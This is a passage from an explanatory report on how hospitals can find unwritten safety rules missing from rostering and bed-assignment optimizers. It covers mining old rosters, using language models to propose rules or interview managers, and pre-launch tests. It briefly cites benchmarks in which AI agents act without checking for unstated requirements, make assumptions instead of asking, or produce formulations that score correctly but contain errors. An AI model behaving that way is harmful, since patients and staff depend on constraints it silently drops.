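The Japanese filter for short-staffed days has a similar purpose, but it also discards useful evidence, because on those days the manager has to decide which rule to break first. A manager who denies everyone their preferred days off rather than leave two beginners alone shows which rule matters more.

### When the rule depends on something the roster doesn't record

Suppose Nurses 1 and 2 in the example roster are experienced, and Nurses 3 and 4 qualified last month. Then only new nurses work the first two nights. If Nurses 1 and 4 swap all their shifts, every night has an experienced nurse, but COUNT-OR learns the same limits. This is true of any such swap, because the limits don't depend on which nurse is which. COUNT-OR therefore can't learn a rule about skill mix, however many rosters it is given. Kumar and colleagues planned to add nurses' skills later.

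Simonis's program can use that kind of information if it is in the input data. In a factory, it can replace each machine with its type and look for rules about types. In a hospital, it could replace each nurse with a grade and might find that every night shift includes a senior nurse. The hospital would also need to supply dates, since a nurse who was new at the start of a three-year record may be the most experienced person on the ward by the end. If the manager relies on having watched a nurse handle a cardiac arrest, and no file mentions this, the program can't link it to the manager's choices.

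The program must also be able to express the rule. Simonis tested it on 15 standard problems, many of them puzzles, with a catalog of 50 general kinds of constraint. In one chess-like puzzle, pieces could attack each other by repeated knight's moves, which the program had no way to express. It still classified every test case correctly, because none of them depended on the missing rule, but most of the new solutions it generated were wrong. Similarly, if a hospital checked learned rules only against old rosters, the rules might classify every roster correctly, and the optimizer could still produce a new one that breaks a missing rule.

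### When a habit looks like a rule

In Ben Said and Mouhoub's seven-day example, Nurses 1 and 5 work exactly the same four days. The data would look the same whether one was supervising the other, they shared a car, or it was a coincidence.

More data can rule out coincidence. Suppose a ward has 30 nurses and picks five at random each night. Any two nurses work the same night about 2.3% of the time. Over three months, about 54 of the 435 possible pairs would never work together, just by chance. Over a year, the expected number falls to 0.09, so if Ana and Ben haven't shared a night all year, there is probably a reason. A program could therefore detect a rule that the manager has kept secret, and would put in writing what the manager had avoided recording.

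Real nurses don't work random nights, so the reason might be harmless. Ana and Ben might be on fixed patterns in opposite weeks, or one of them might have small children and work only weekends. Asking the manager can settle some of these cases. In an example from Balafas and colleagues, a part-time nurse happened to work every weekend in the five sample rosters, so the program included that nurse in a rule about weekend cover. The program can check the rule by proposing a weekend without the nurse. But if the manager rejects any roster in which Cleo works at Christmas, the program will learn a favor as a rule, and the manager's answers will only increase its confidence in that rule.

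### Fifty rosters without four nights in a row

Some dangerous patterns are rare even on wards with no rule against them. Suppose four nights in a row would occur by chance in 5% of rosters. The chance that one roster doesn't contain the pattern is 0.95, so for 50 independent rosters the chance is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

So a ward with no rule against four nights in a row would still produce 50 rosters without such a run about 8% of the time. If a program checked 1,000 patterns like this, none of them forbidden by a rule, about 77 would be missing from all 50 rosters by chance.

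The program would need 90 rosters, or seven and a half years of monthly ones, to reduce the 8% to below 1%. A pattern that would occur in only 1% of rosters has a 61% chance of being absent from 50 rosters by luck. These figures are optimistic because rosters from the same ward aren't independent, since the same people with the same preferences tend to produce the same patterns.

A program could ban every pattern it hasn't seen, as the Japanese one does at first. This would prevent four nights in a row whether or not anybody had a rule against it, but it would also ban many harmless patterns. With day shifts merged, the nursing home had four possible entries for each day, including a day off, which allow 16,384 different seven-day sequences. The program permitted only 1,845 sequences in total, counting every length from two to seven days. Many of the banned sequences make no sense, but some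 were surely fine.

In seven of the 12 test months, no schedule satisfied all these bans. The program had no information about which bans protected anyone, so it turned them into soft constraints by length, starting with seven-day sequences and moving to shorter ones where necessary. That is a reasonable way to get a schedule, but the longest sequences are also the ones that reveal fatigue building up over a week.

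### Which safety rules leave a trace

Past schedules are most useful for rules that had many chances to be broken, that managers nearly always kept, and that depend only on recorded facts. Here is how this applies to some of the rules discussed so far:

| Rule | Could a program find it in past schedules? |
|---|---|
| No more than four nights in a row | Yes, if longer runs would otherwise be common |
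| Ana and Ben never share a night | Yes, with about a year of rosters, if the program checks pairs of names |
| Somebody on duty also worked the day before | Yes, if the program counts staff shared between days |
| An experienced nurse every night | Only if the data show when each nurse qualified |
| A nurse who made a drug error is never in charge at night | Only if the rosters show who was in charge, and then without the reason |
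| No late slot for a diabetic patient who must fast | Only if the booking data include both facts |
| Two rooms that share ventilation | No, because bed managers don't know about it or follow it |

This approach has its clearest advantage in finding the rule about having worked the day before. Because handmade rosters almost always obey that rule, it is hard to find in an interview but easy to find by counting. Somebody still has to think of counting the staff shared between days, a count that neither COUNT-OR nor the four Japanese templates include, but a program can try thousands of counts with little computation.

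Most of the regularities found in past schedules won't be safety rules, and no manager has time to review thousands of them. The builders could shorten the list by running the optimizer first and keeping only the regularities that its draft schedule breaks. For example, if every day in the old rosters had someone on duty who had also worked the day before, and the draft has a Wednesday with no such person, the builders can show the manager that Wednesday and ask whether it matters.

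## Can language models supply or draw out the missing rules?

A program that counts patterns in old rosters can find that nearly every shift included someone who had worked the day before, but it can't explain why that would matter to a patient. A large language model might be able to, because its training text probably includes nursing textbooks and hospital policies. Hospitals could use such a model to propose rules that nobody has mentioned, to interview the ward manager, or to turn the manager's plain sentences into constraints for a solver. The evidence is strongest for the last use, which helps only after somebody has stated the rule.

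### Proposing rules that nobody mentioned

Much of what schedulers leave unsaid is general clinical knowledge. Textbooks explain why a nurse looking after an infectious patient shouldn't also look after one with a very weak immune system, and why a diabetic patient who has to fast should have an early slot. A language model would probably list both rules if asked which ones a scheduler might forget.

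Nobody seems to have published a test of this in clinical scheduling. The nearest evidence is the radiotherapy study, in which Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.4 written rules based on advice from their department's therapists. Early drafts put second treatments too late in the day and left some patients without an appointment although the machines had room. In other drafts, one machine finished several hours before the rest. The researchers had to add an instruction for each problem, including one to book every patient, which a booking clerk would hardly need to be told. They also had to repeat important rules because the model applied them inconsistently when they appeared only once.

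The model may have had the relevant knowledge despite these failures. The researchers asked it to make a schedule, not to list what their instructions had left out. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), which concerns optimization problems in general, describes a model that at first omitted a basic rule about flows through a network. The model could identify the problem as a standard type, and it included the rule when the researchers asked it to formulate that type. A hospital might get a better list of missing rules by asking a model what a charge nurse would check before approving a night roster.

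The radiotherapy study also suggests what such a list could miss. Over six weeks and 2,043 real appointments, the clinic's own schedule averaged 466 minutes of idle gaps a day, while ChatGPT's three versions averaged between 107 and 230. The clinic ran overtime on 20% of days, and ChatGPT's schedules had no overtime. But Zhang and colleagues caution that the clinic may have been working under constraints the study didn't capture. Some of the gaps may have been left open for urgent patients. How much open time a clinic needs depends on its own patients, so a model can't get the number from a textbook.

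### How models handle what people leave unsaid

Several recent benchmarks test whether AI agents respect requirements that users don't state, though none of those described here involves clinical scheduling. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and expects it to keep files that have no backup. The user doesn't tell the assistant to check for backups, though it is able to.

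The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. A common failure was acting without first looking for relevant information, such as a clash in the calendar. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the score doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

Those models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones are much better at finding hidden information. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on hidden company knowledge by asking eight questions three times each. In one version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in 1 of 24 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 13 and Claude Fable 5.1 in 18. Claude Fable 5.1 got six questions right every time and two wrong every time, so repeating a question didn't help.

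An agent that searches a hospital's files could find some rules that neither interviews nor old rosters would reveal. For example, the engineers' drawings might show that two patient rooms share ventilation. But the agent won't find out that Ana is afraid to call Ben at night if nobody has written it down.

Models can also miss a requirement that they don't have to search for. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Across this and two similar scenarios, six of the seven models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, so the short distance seems to have influenced the answers more than the purpose of the trip did. A long list of shift requests might similarly distract a model from the purpose of a night shift.

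What counts as common sense also varies. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for AI agents and found that 61% left their safety and security requirements implicit and differed on what an agent should take for granted. Hospitals differ too, as the British policies did on consecutive working days. A model could reasonably propose that a ward needs a limit on those days, but it would have to guess the number.

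### Learning from a manager's corrections

Builders can give a language model more evidence of the missing rules by including the changes that managers make to the software's rosters. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge is embedded in what experts do, so a model can learn it from their decisions and put it into words.

Missing rules are hard to infer from corrections because one correction can fit many rules. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory where each machine needs a motor, but nobody has told the software. The software plans three machines and no motors, and the planner changes this to two of each. The rule "never build more than two machines" would explain that correction equally well. A program given only the numbers has no basis for choosing the true rule, whereas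 a language model can use the meanings of the words "machine" and "motor".

TACIT combines a language model with an optimizer in two ways. The language model can propose a kind of rule, and the optimizer then works out its numbers and checks whether the rule explains the corrections. Alternatively, the optimizer finds a formula that separates the corrected plans from the originals, and the language model turns it into a general rule that people can read.

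The researchers tested this on 38 faulty optimization models from fields such as vehicle routing and computing. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, TACIT repaired 78.9% of them in at least one of five runs, compared with 60.5% for the language model alone. The average success rate for a single run was 64.2% for TACIT and 46.8% for the language model alone. A repair counted only if it led to near-optimal decisions on all 256 new test cases.

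Each run used 128 examples, which would take a ward that makes a roster every four weeks almost ten years to produce, though TACIT still worked well with fewer. The main tests used ideal corrections computed from the true rules. When corrections could be up to 5% worse than the best possible, the success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. Real edits would be messier, and some of Hartford's reflected managers' own preferences. A model could easily mistake a favor for a safety rule and supply a convincing reason for it.

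### Models as interviewers

A model could interview every ward manager in a hospital, which a human analyst would rarely have time to do. The evidence so far comes from software development and general optimization. *LLMREI* (2025) tested interviewing chatbots in 33 simulated interviews about software requirements. The chatbots drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many common mistakes as a human interviewer.

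*ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested six models in a simulated environment for measuring interviewing skill. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that in these tests, models using free-form chat often had trouble uncovering implicit requirements and tended to ask generic questions early on. The requirements they missed may be the ones that matter most for clinical scheduling.

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, ran a more detailed test. They took 100 fully described optimization problems and removed a total of 178 facts that could change the mathematics, such as whether a delivery driver has to return to the depot. A model then questioned a simulated user until the model declared that it had enough information. The user answered only what the model asked.

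The best of four models, Opus 4.8, found all the important missing facts in 58.3% of runs, although the average problem had fewer than two facts missing. It averaged about three questions per problem. In some runs it made assumptions instead of asking, for example that the driver returns to the depot.

Ge and colleagues got better results by having the model keep a list of gaps in the problem and base its questions on that list. With multiple-choice questions, this raised the success rate of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the average number of questions rose from about two to ten. With open questions, the success rate rose only from 47.2% to 53.8%, and an automated judge found that the model had stopped too early in 40.6% of runs.

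Finding a missing safety rule is worth ten questions, so a hospital should probably make its interviewer keep asking after the model would have stopped. It should also let managers reject the suggested answers. In the basic multiple-choice version, all three of the model's options were wrong for 132 of 1,129 audited answers, and the user had to write in a correction.

These scores probably overstate how well a model would do with a ward manager. Every missing fact came from a written description, whereas people tend not to write down the rules a manager leaves unstated. The simulated users could also explain every fact on request and had no secrets. A real manager might talk more freely to a machine about the nurse who made a drug error, or say less because the hospital keeps the transcript. The test was harder than real life in one respect, because real managers sometimes volunteer information.

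### "Don't leave the new ones alone at night"

Suppose the interview succeeds, and the manager of the invented six-nurse ward says, "Don't leave the new ones alone at night." The solver needs a formula, in which x(n, d) is 1 if nurse n works night d and otherwise 0. The sentence has at least three readings, each of which applies to every new nurse n and every night d:

- Company: x(n, d) ≤ Σ x(m, d), adding over all the other nurses m. A new nurse is never the only nurse on duty.
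- Experience: x(n, d) ≤ Σ x(m, d), adding over the experienced nurses m. A new nurse always works with an experienced one.
- Mentor: x(n, d) ≤ x(mentor of n, d). A new nurse always works with their own mentor.

Eve, Finn and Gita are experienced, and they mentor Hal, Iris and Jo respectively. The three readings disagree about this roster:

| Night | On duty | Company | Experience | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
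| Saturday | Finn, Hal | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sunday | Iris, Jo | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Monday | Eve, Gita | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The company reading allows all 90 of the ward's possible rosters, the experience reading allows 36, and the mentor reading allows 6. If a model chose the company reading, what the manager said would have no effect, and the software would still put two new nurses on Sunday to satisfy their shift requests.

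Real hospitals use several versions of this rule. The Yamanashi model that Nabeshima and colleagues describe has constraints on the minimum number of nurses from each experience group, the total skill level of a shift, and pairs such as a mentor and a novice. Some wards use both the group minimums and the skill total, but a shift there needs to meet only one of them. If each new nurse counted as one skill point and a night needed three points, three new nurses could staff it by themselves.

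The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean newly qualified or new to the ward, and the formula needs a cutoff, such as six months or a year. A model can guess one, but *SAILOR* (2026), a study of optimization requests with missing numbers, warns that a plausible guess may produce working code that solves a different problem than the user intended.

The manager can settle which reading is right without looking at any formulas. If they reject the Sunday in the table and accept the Saturday, they mean the experience reading, or something close to it.

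### From plain sentences to a working roster

Models can follow a long list of rules once the rules are clear. In *Automating Rule-Compliant and Equitable Call Schedules for Orthopedic Surgery Residents*, Vivekanantha, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 make 28-day on-call schedules for simulated trainee surgeons, based on a Canadian program. A separate program checked each schedule against 14 rules and made the model start again if the schedule broke one. In 28 of 30 runs, this produced a schedule that followed every rule, usually within minutes and for less than a dollar.

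In this study's version of the rule about new staff, each trainee's record shows whether they need backup, and those who do must be on call with a senior trainee. That avoids having to define "new", but somebody who knows the trainees has to fill in the record. The rules came from a meeting with the chief residents and from professional guidelines, so the study didn't test whether the model could have found them. The checking program would also accept a schedule that broke an unstated fifteenth rule.

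Models seem to do better when they write code for a solver than when they write the roster themselves. *ASTOR* includes 15 nurse-rostering problems described in words, with phrases such as "strongly prefers" in place of penalty weights. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a roster directly, it never found the best one, and in 13 cases it broke a hard constraint or produced no roster. When it wrote solver code, it found the best roster in nine cases and came within two penalty points of the best in the other six. A missing nurse adds 100 points, so those gaps probably had more to do with shift requests than with staffing.

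A ward's own rules may be harder for language models to translate than standard ones, because they are additions to the textbook version of the scheduling problem. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that more complicated wording had little effect on models' accuracy with familiar optimization problems, but that adding even a simple constraint lowered it substantially. The paper attributes this to models' reliance on patterns from textbook versions of these problems.

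Checking the software's best score against a known answer won't catch every mistranslation. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 6,292 formulations written by models. For some models, up to 31.1% of the formulations that reached the correct score still contained an error. Typical errors include writing "at most two" for "exactly two", or leaving out a constraint that doesn't matter in the test case. The same could happen on the invented ward, where the best roster scores 2 under both the experience and the mentor readings, so no one could tell from the score which rule the builders had entered.

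### A sensible rule that protects nobody

Suppose the ward manager has said nothing about experience, and a model generates a rule requiring two experienced nurses every night, so that one is always there when the other takes a break. No roster for the invented ward can satisfy this rule, because the ward has three experienced nurses who each work one night, and the rule would need six. It might be good practice on a larger ward.

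The builders might then make it a soft constraint, with a penalty for each experienced nurse missing from a night. A safe roster is one experienced nurse short on each of the three nights, for a total of three. An unsafe roster is two short on one night, one on another and none on the third, which is also three. All 90 rosters get the same penalty, so the rule has no effect, and the software again puts two new nurses on Sunday. Squaring each shortfall, as the Yamanashi system does, would help, because safe rosters would then get a penalty of 3 and unsafe ones 5.

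The proposed rule also makes the gap harder to notice, because anyone who checks whether the software has a rule about experience at night will find one. If the builders ask the ward manager whether two experienced nurses would be a good idea, the manager will probably agree, and may not think to mention that at least one is essential.

General medical knowledge is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask than for setting the rule. Builders could turn each rule a model proposes into a question for the manager, with an example of a night schedule that would break it, and add a constraint only after the manager answers. If the manager says, "Two would be nice, but I'd never go without one," the builders learn that the minimum is one, even though the model proposed two.

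## Which tests before launch reveal a missing rule?

Builders can use interviews, old rosters and language models to add rules to a scheduler's list, but they can't tell from the list whether it is complete. Once the software works, they can test it for missing rules. They can start from the harms they want to prevent, make the software produce schedules it rarely would otherwise, run it alongside the people who do the job now, or hide some known rules from the people searching and count how many they find. Many hospitals will also rely on a manager to approve each schedule, but that safeguard begins only after launch.

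### Working back from the harm

Hazard analysis starts with what could hurt someone and works back to the rules that would prevent it. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because a person or a program gave an instruction that was unsafe in the circumstances, as an optimizer with a missing rule does.

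STPA has four steps. Here they are for software that assigns beds in a hospital where two rooms share ventilation:

1. Name the loss and the condition that leads to it. A patient catches a serious infection in hospital because they breathed air from an infectious patient's room.
2. Draw who controls what. The software proposes beds, the bed manager approves them, the infection team orders isolation, and the laboratory sends test results back.
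3. Take each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Ask why the person or program would give that instruction.

The third step uses four standard prompts, and each can produce a rule:

| Prompt | Unsafe bed assignment | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is missing | The software leaves a patient in a shared room after a positive test | Reassign the patient as soon as the result arrives |
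| The instruction itself causes harm | It puts a transplant patient in room 7 while a patient with tuberculosis is in room 8, which shares its ventilation | Never put two such patients in those rooms at once |
| The timing is wrong | It gives room 8 to the next patient before the air has cleared | Keep the room empty for a set time |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | It ends isolation after one negative test when the hospital requires two | Continue isolation until the infection team ends it |

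Hazard analysis can reveal the rule about rooms 7 and 8, because it requires somebody to ask how air might get from one room to the other. Interviews with bed managers and past bed plans would not reveal it. A team of only bed managers and programmers might not think to ask the hospital's engineers.

The fourth step helps tell the four faults apart. The software might put those two patients in rooms 7 and 8 because it has no record of the ventilation (omitted), because a programmer entered the wrong room numbers (misbuilt), or because the penalty was too small (underweighted). Or the bed manager might knowingly accept the risk on a night when the hospital is full (overruled).

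England already has two standards that call for hazard analysis, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organizations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, to 2018. Manufacturers must manage clinical risk in proportion to its size, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the developer and the adopter must each do a risk assessment. The developer's documents include a hazard log, which, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, must track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.

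Care organizations must "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a duty to comply that can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. All 11 of its 2025 focus groups on the standards identified important gaps, including the governance of AI, and a public consultation closed in September 2026. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official record of DCB0160, still lists that standard as active.

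The two standards divide the work sensibly, but the division can let a missing rule go unnoticed. The manufacturer's analysts know what the objective rewards, and the hospital's staff know which patients can't share air. Unless they go through the prompts together, each side may assume the other has covered the problem. Some suppliers might also argue that a staff roster isn't health IT because it contains no patient data, but a hospital could still insist on the analysis when it buys the software.

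No study seems to have measured how many unwritten scheduling rules STPA uncovers. The closest evidence concerns failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works in the opposite direction. A team lists the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. Two teams at hospitals in one NHS trust did this for the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the kind of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. A senior doctor who read the results noticed that the teams had also left out checking for allergies.

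These failures are familiar, and the teams may have considered them too obvious to mention. If so, hazard analysis has the same weakness as an interview. Shebl and colleagues recommend using sources beyond the team's own experience, and a list of past incidents would have helped here. It would help less with finding a missing rostering rule, because incident reports rarely mention the roster.

FMEA teams usually rank failures by multiplying three scores out of ten, for severity, probability and how hard the failure is to detect. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 for probability ranks the same as one that scores 8 and 3, if both are equally hard to detect. Nurses finishing late could rank as high as an unrecognized cardiac arrest at night. Shebl and colleagues call the multiplication mathematically flawed, because the scores only put failures in order and don't measure how much worse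 one is than another. Builders who use hazard analysis to find rules should keep severe harms on the list, however rare they seem.

### Pushing the objective to extremes

To make a stress schedule, the builders deliberately change the objective so that clinicians can inspect what the software does when it optimizes for the wrong things. This can expose missing rules that an ordinary draft happens to follow.

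Suppose a ward has a four-bed room and several single rooms. The scheduling software gets 3 points for putting a patient in the type of room they asked for and loses 1 point for each single room in use, to account for cleaning. A patient with unexplained diarrhea has asked for a single room. Granting the request is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the software assigns one. The bed manager sees nothing wrong with the plan and doesn't mention the rule about keeping such patients out of shared rooms.

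The builders then set the value of requests to zero. Using a single room now only lowers the score by a point, so the software puts the patient in the four-bed room. The bed manager objects at once. Without this test, the hospital might not have found the gap until a year later, when somebody lowered the value of requests for an unrelated reason.

A simple procedure is to make two schedules for each term in the objective, one with its weight at zero and one with a weight so large that the term outranks all the others. The hard constraints stay as they are. The German bed model from Schäfer's team has four terms, so this gives eight plans plus the normal one. If a bed manager spends ten minutes on each, the review takes an hour and a half. The builders should change one weight at a time, because a manager who sees a plan with many faults may object only to the most annoying one.

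Extreme weights won't reliably expose a rule if no term in the objective favors breaking it. The builders can then give each possible assignment a random score, run the solver, and repeat with new scores. On the invented ward with six nurses and three nights, every one of the 90 rosters is equally likely to come out on top, and 60% of them leave two new nurses alone. The chance that five such runs show the ward manager at least one unsafe night is:

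1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99

On a real ward an unsafe pattern may be much rarer, and the manager would have to look through more rosters to find it.

The nearest published example is *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which describes rostering software for 156 nurses in eight departments at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The software's objective weighted five goals: equal workloads, shift preferences, skill mix, legal compliance and efficient staffing. Four nurse managers and two informatics specialists had agreed on the weights. The researchers then reran the optimizer with seven sets of weights on the same 48 monthly department schedules. The share of preferences met ranged from 74.8% to 89.1%, and workloads were most unequal when efficient staffing had the largest weight.

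This shows that the weights matter, but the test wasn't designed to find missing rules. The researchers compared the rosters by calculated scores, and the managers' own weights came out best, with 82.1 out of 100 on a combined quality score. No nurses inspected the rosters, and a score built from listed criteria doesn't fall when a roster breaks an unlisted rule. The changes to the weights were also mild, since the weight on equal workloads only went from 0.20 to 0.40. The hospital could reuse the same setup as a stress test by choosing more extreme weights and printing the nightly staff lists for a few charge nurses to inspect.

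Other stress tests keep the objective the same and change the conditions. In *Evaluating the Resilience of ICU Nurse Staffing Standard Operating Procedures*, Bashatah and Bashatah (2026) simulated a 20-bed intensive care unit with a surge of patients, a shortage of nurses, or both, and ran each of three staffing procedures 100 times in each scenario. A simulation can only count harms its builders included. But it would be useful to show a ward manager a roster made for a week with a third of the staff off sick, because it reveals which rule the software breaks first.

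### Running the software in the shadows

In shadow running, the software works on live data while people keep making the real decisions, and the builders compare its output with those decisions. Medical researchers often call this a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines it as putting an AI system into a hospital's operational systems without letting it affect patient care, and lists local performance, data security and fit with the staff's workflow among the things it can test.

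A silent trial can find faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's score is the probability that it gives a higher risk to an infant with an obstruction than to one without, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first silent trial. The trial data differed from the earlier data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney, and the image format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

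*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how clinical AI performs after development. Only 18 studies met its criteria, many of them in radiology. Besides accuracy, these studies measured things like the number of admissions, the mix of patients, failures to send an image to the right program, and user feedback. In one study, researchers monitored a model that predicts blood-culture results but did not show doctors its output. The paper also cites a 2026 review of such "silent trials", which found that researchers name and report them in different ways and that no formal guidance exists.

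Little of this concerns scheduling. El Arab and colleagues excluded 12 papers because the AI was non-clinical or purely administrative, a category that probably covers most rostering software. Schedules are also harder to check than predictions. Doctors can check a prediction that an infant's kidney is obstructed because they eventually learn whether it was, but nobody works a shadow roster, so its effects can't be observed. The builders can only compare the shadow roster with the manager's and ask about the differences.

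Bed assignment suits this approach well because the decisions come one at a time. Suppose a bed manager places 20 patients a day, and the software would have chosen a clearly different bed for eight of them. It might have put a confused patient at the end of the corridor, where the manager chose the room opposite the nurses' station. An analyst can ask for the reason within the hour, while the manager still remembers it. Over two weeks, the analyst would ask 112 questions. The manager should choose before seeing the software's suggestion, since people sometimes defer to a computer. After each decision, the builders should also update the software with the bed the patient actually got, so that its later suggestions are based on which beds are really free.

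Comparing rosters entry by entry doesn't work, because two equally good rosters for thirty nurses over 28 days might differ in hundreds of their 840 entries. It would be better to compare whole nights and ask the manager which nights in the software's roster they would refuse to work with.

Some differences will be habits the hospital wants to end. Before the Taiwanese hospital introduced its software, novices made up 27% of the nurses but worked 42% of the night shifts in the study's count. Afterwards they worked 27% of them. A shadow run would have shown this difference in every department's roster. The old pattern looks like a privilege of seniority, and moving experienced nurses to nights may well be safer. Builders should still ask before they remove such a pattern.

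Shadow running can't reveal a rule if the situation it covers doesn't come up. If a rule matters on average once every 60 days, at random, the chance that it comes up in a four-week run is:

1 − e^(−28/60) ≈ 37%

The builders would need about six months for a 95% chance. A four-week run in July also won't contain a flu outbreak or Christmas.

### Hiding rules on purpose

None of these tests reveals how good it is at finding rules, because nobody knows how many there were to find. Builders can get around this by creating gaps of a known size. Some software testers do something similar when they plant errors in a program and count how many their colleagues catch. For a hospital's roster, the test could work like this:

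1. Experienced ward managers agree on 40 rules.
2. Someone outside the project deletes ten of them, and removes every trace of those ten from the documents and the software.
3. Separate analysts, who have never seen the full list, each try one method of finding missing rules.
4. The outsider counts how many of the ten each analyst recovers.

A hospital without 40 agreed rules could start from published ones, such as NHS Wales' *Rostering Principles* (2026), a national framework for nursing that grew out of a comparison of differing local policies.

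Here are some invented results, with the deleted rules numbered from 1 to 10:

| Method | Rules recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Draft review | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 6 |
| Learning from old rosters | 8, 9 | 2 |

A hospital that can use only two methods should choose ones that find different rules. In the example, interviews and draft review have the highest individual totals but together find seven rules, while interviews and old rosters find eight. No method in the example finds rule 10.

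The test also gives a rough estimate of how many real rules remain unfound. Suppose a method recovers seven of the ten deleted rules, and the analyst using it also finds 14 rules that weren't on the list of 40. If the method also finds 70% of the unlisted rules, there are 14 / 0.7 = 20 of them, and six are still missing. But because ten rules is a small sample, the method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The 14 could therefore be nearly all of the unlisted rules or only about a third of them.

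The estimate is also likely to be too optimistic, because somebody has already stated every deleted rule, and rules that nobody has stated are probably harder to find. Choosing the ten at random from written rules makes the estimate more optimistic still, since few written rules concern who works with whom. The outsider could correct for this by choosing at least half of the ten from rules about combinations of staff.

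A deleted rule can also remain available to the people or software in the test. Ward managers who helped write the list would remember the rule in an interview, so the analysts should interview managers from other wards that follow the same rules. A language model may have seen published rules in training and would recover those more easily than one ward's private rules. If another rule implies the deleted one, the software will still follow the deleted rule, so the deletion will do no harm and draft review will not detect it.

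Nobody seems to have published such a test with ward managers. In the nearest equivalent, Ge and colleagues tested whether models acting as interviewers could recover facts missing from written problems.

### Estimating how many rules are still missing

A hospital can make another estimate without deleting anything by having two teams look for rules separately. Ecologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

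Suppose team A finds 20 rules, team B finds 15, and 10 rules are on both lists. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, which is half. If team B finds half of all rules, its 15 are half of the total, so the total is 30. In general:

total ≈ (rules A found × rules B found) / rules both found = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different rules, so about five are still missing. This estimate is sensitive to the overlap: with 12 shared rules instead of 10, it would be two missing rules, and with eight, it would be ten or eleven.

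The formula assumes that a rule team A found is no easier for team B to find than any other rule. In practice, some rules are easier than others for everyone to find. Suppose a ward has 40 rules, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 18 rules per team. On average, both teams find 20 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 of the same easy rules and 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 of the same hard ones, for a total of 13. The formula then estimates 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 rules. The teams have found 23 between them, so they would conclude that two are missing when the real number is 17.

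Rules that everybody takes for granted cause the largest error in the estimate. If 12 rules on the first ward were so obvious that neither team would ever write them down, the teams would still list 20 and 15 rules, with 10 in common. The estimate would still be five missing rules, although 17 were actually missing.

The two antibiotic teams show how this could happen. Each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists, so together they found 83. The formula gives a total of about 147, which indicates that many failures, about 64, were still to be found. But neither list included missed doses, although staff reported them more often than any other failure. If common failures were easy to notice, at least one team should have caught this one. Both teams were hospital staff thinking about the same two drugs, and they may have had the same idea of what was too obvious to mention.

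The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of nurses and the other of engineers, their different knowledge may lead them to find different rules, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate of missing rules. The same happens if the teams describe one rule in different words and nobody notices the match. Hospitals should still prefer teams with different backgrounds, because finding more rules matters more than accurately estimating how many remain. When two similar teams agree on almost everything, the hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum.

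### Does a manager's approval make up for a missing rule?

If all these tests miss a rule, the last safeguard is usually a person who has to approve the schedule. HCA, for example, says that nursing leaders, not its Timpani software, make the final decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which relays a report by *Wired*.

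The best evidence on approval in hospitals comes from Drake's *The ‘Robust’ roster*, which covers 42 roster periods on 15 wards between November 2009 and January 2013. Drake examined how factors at different stages of rostering related to the number of shifts that broke a rule. The number of staff requests made no difference, but how managers filled the shifts before approval (by request, by hand or automatically) had a marked effect, as did the number of changes after approval.

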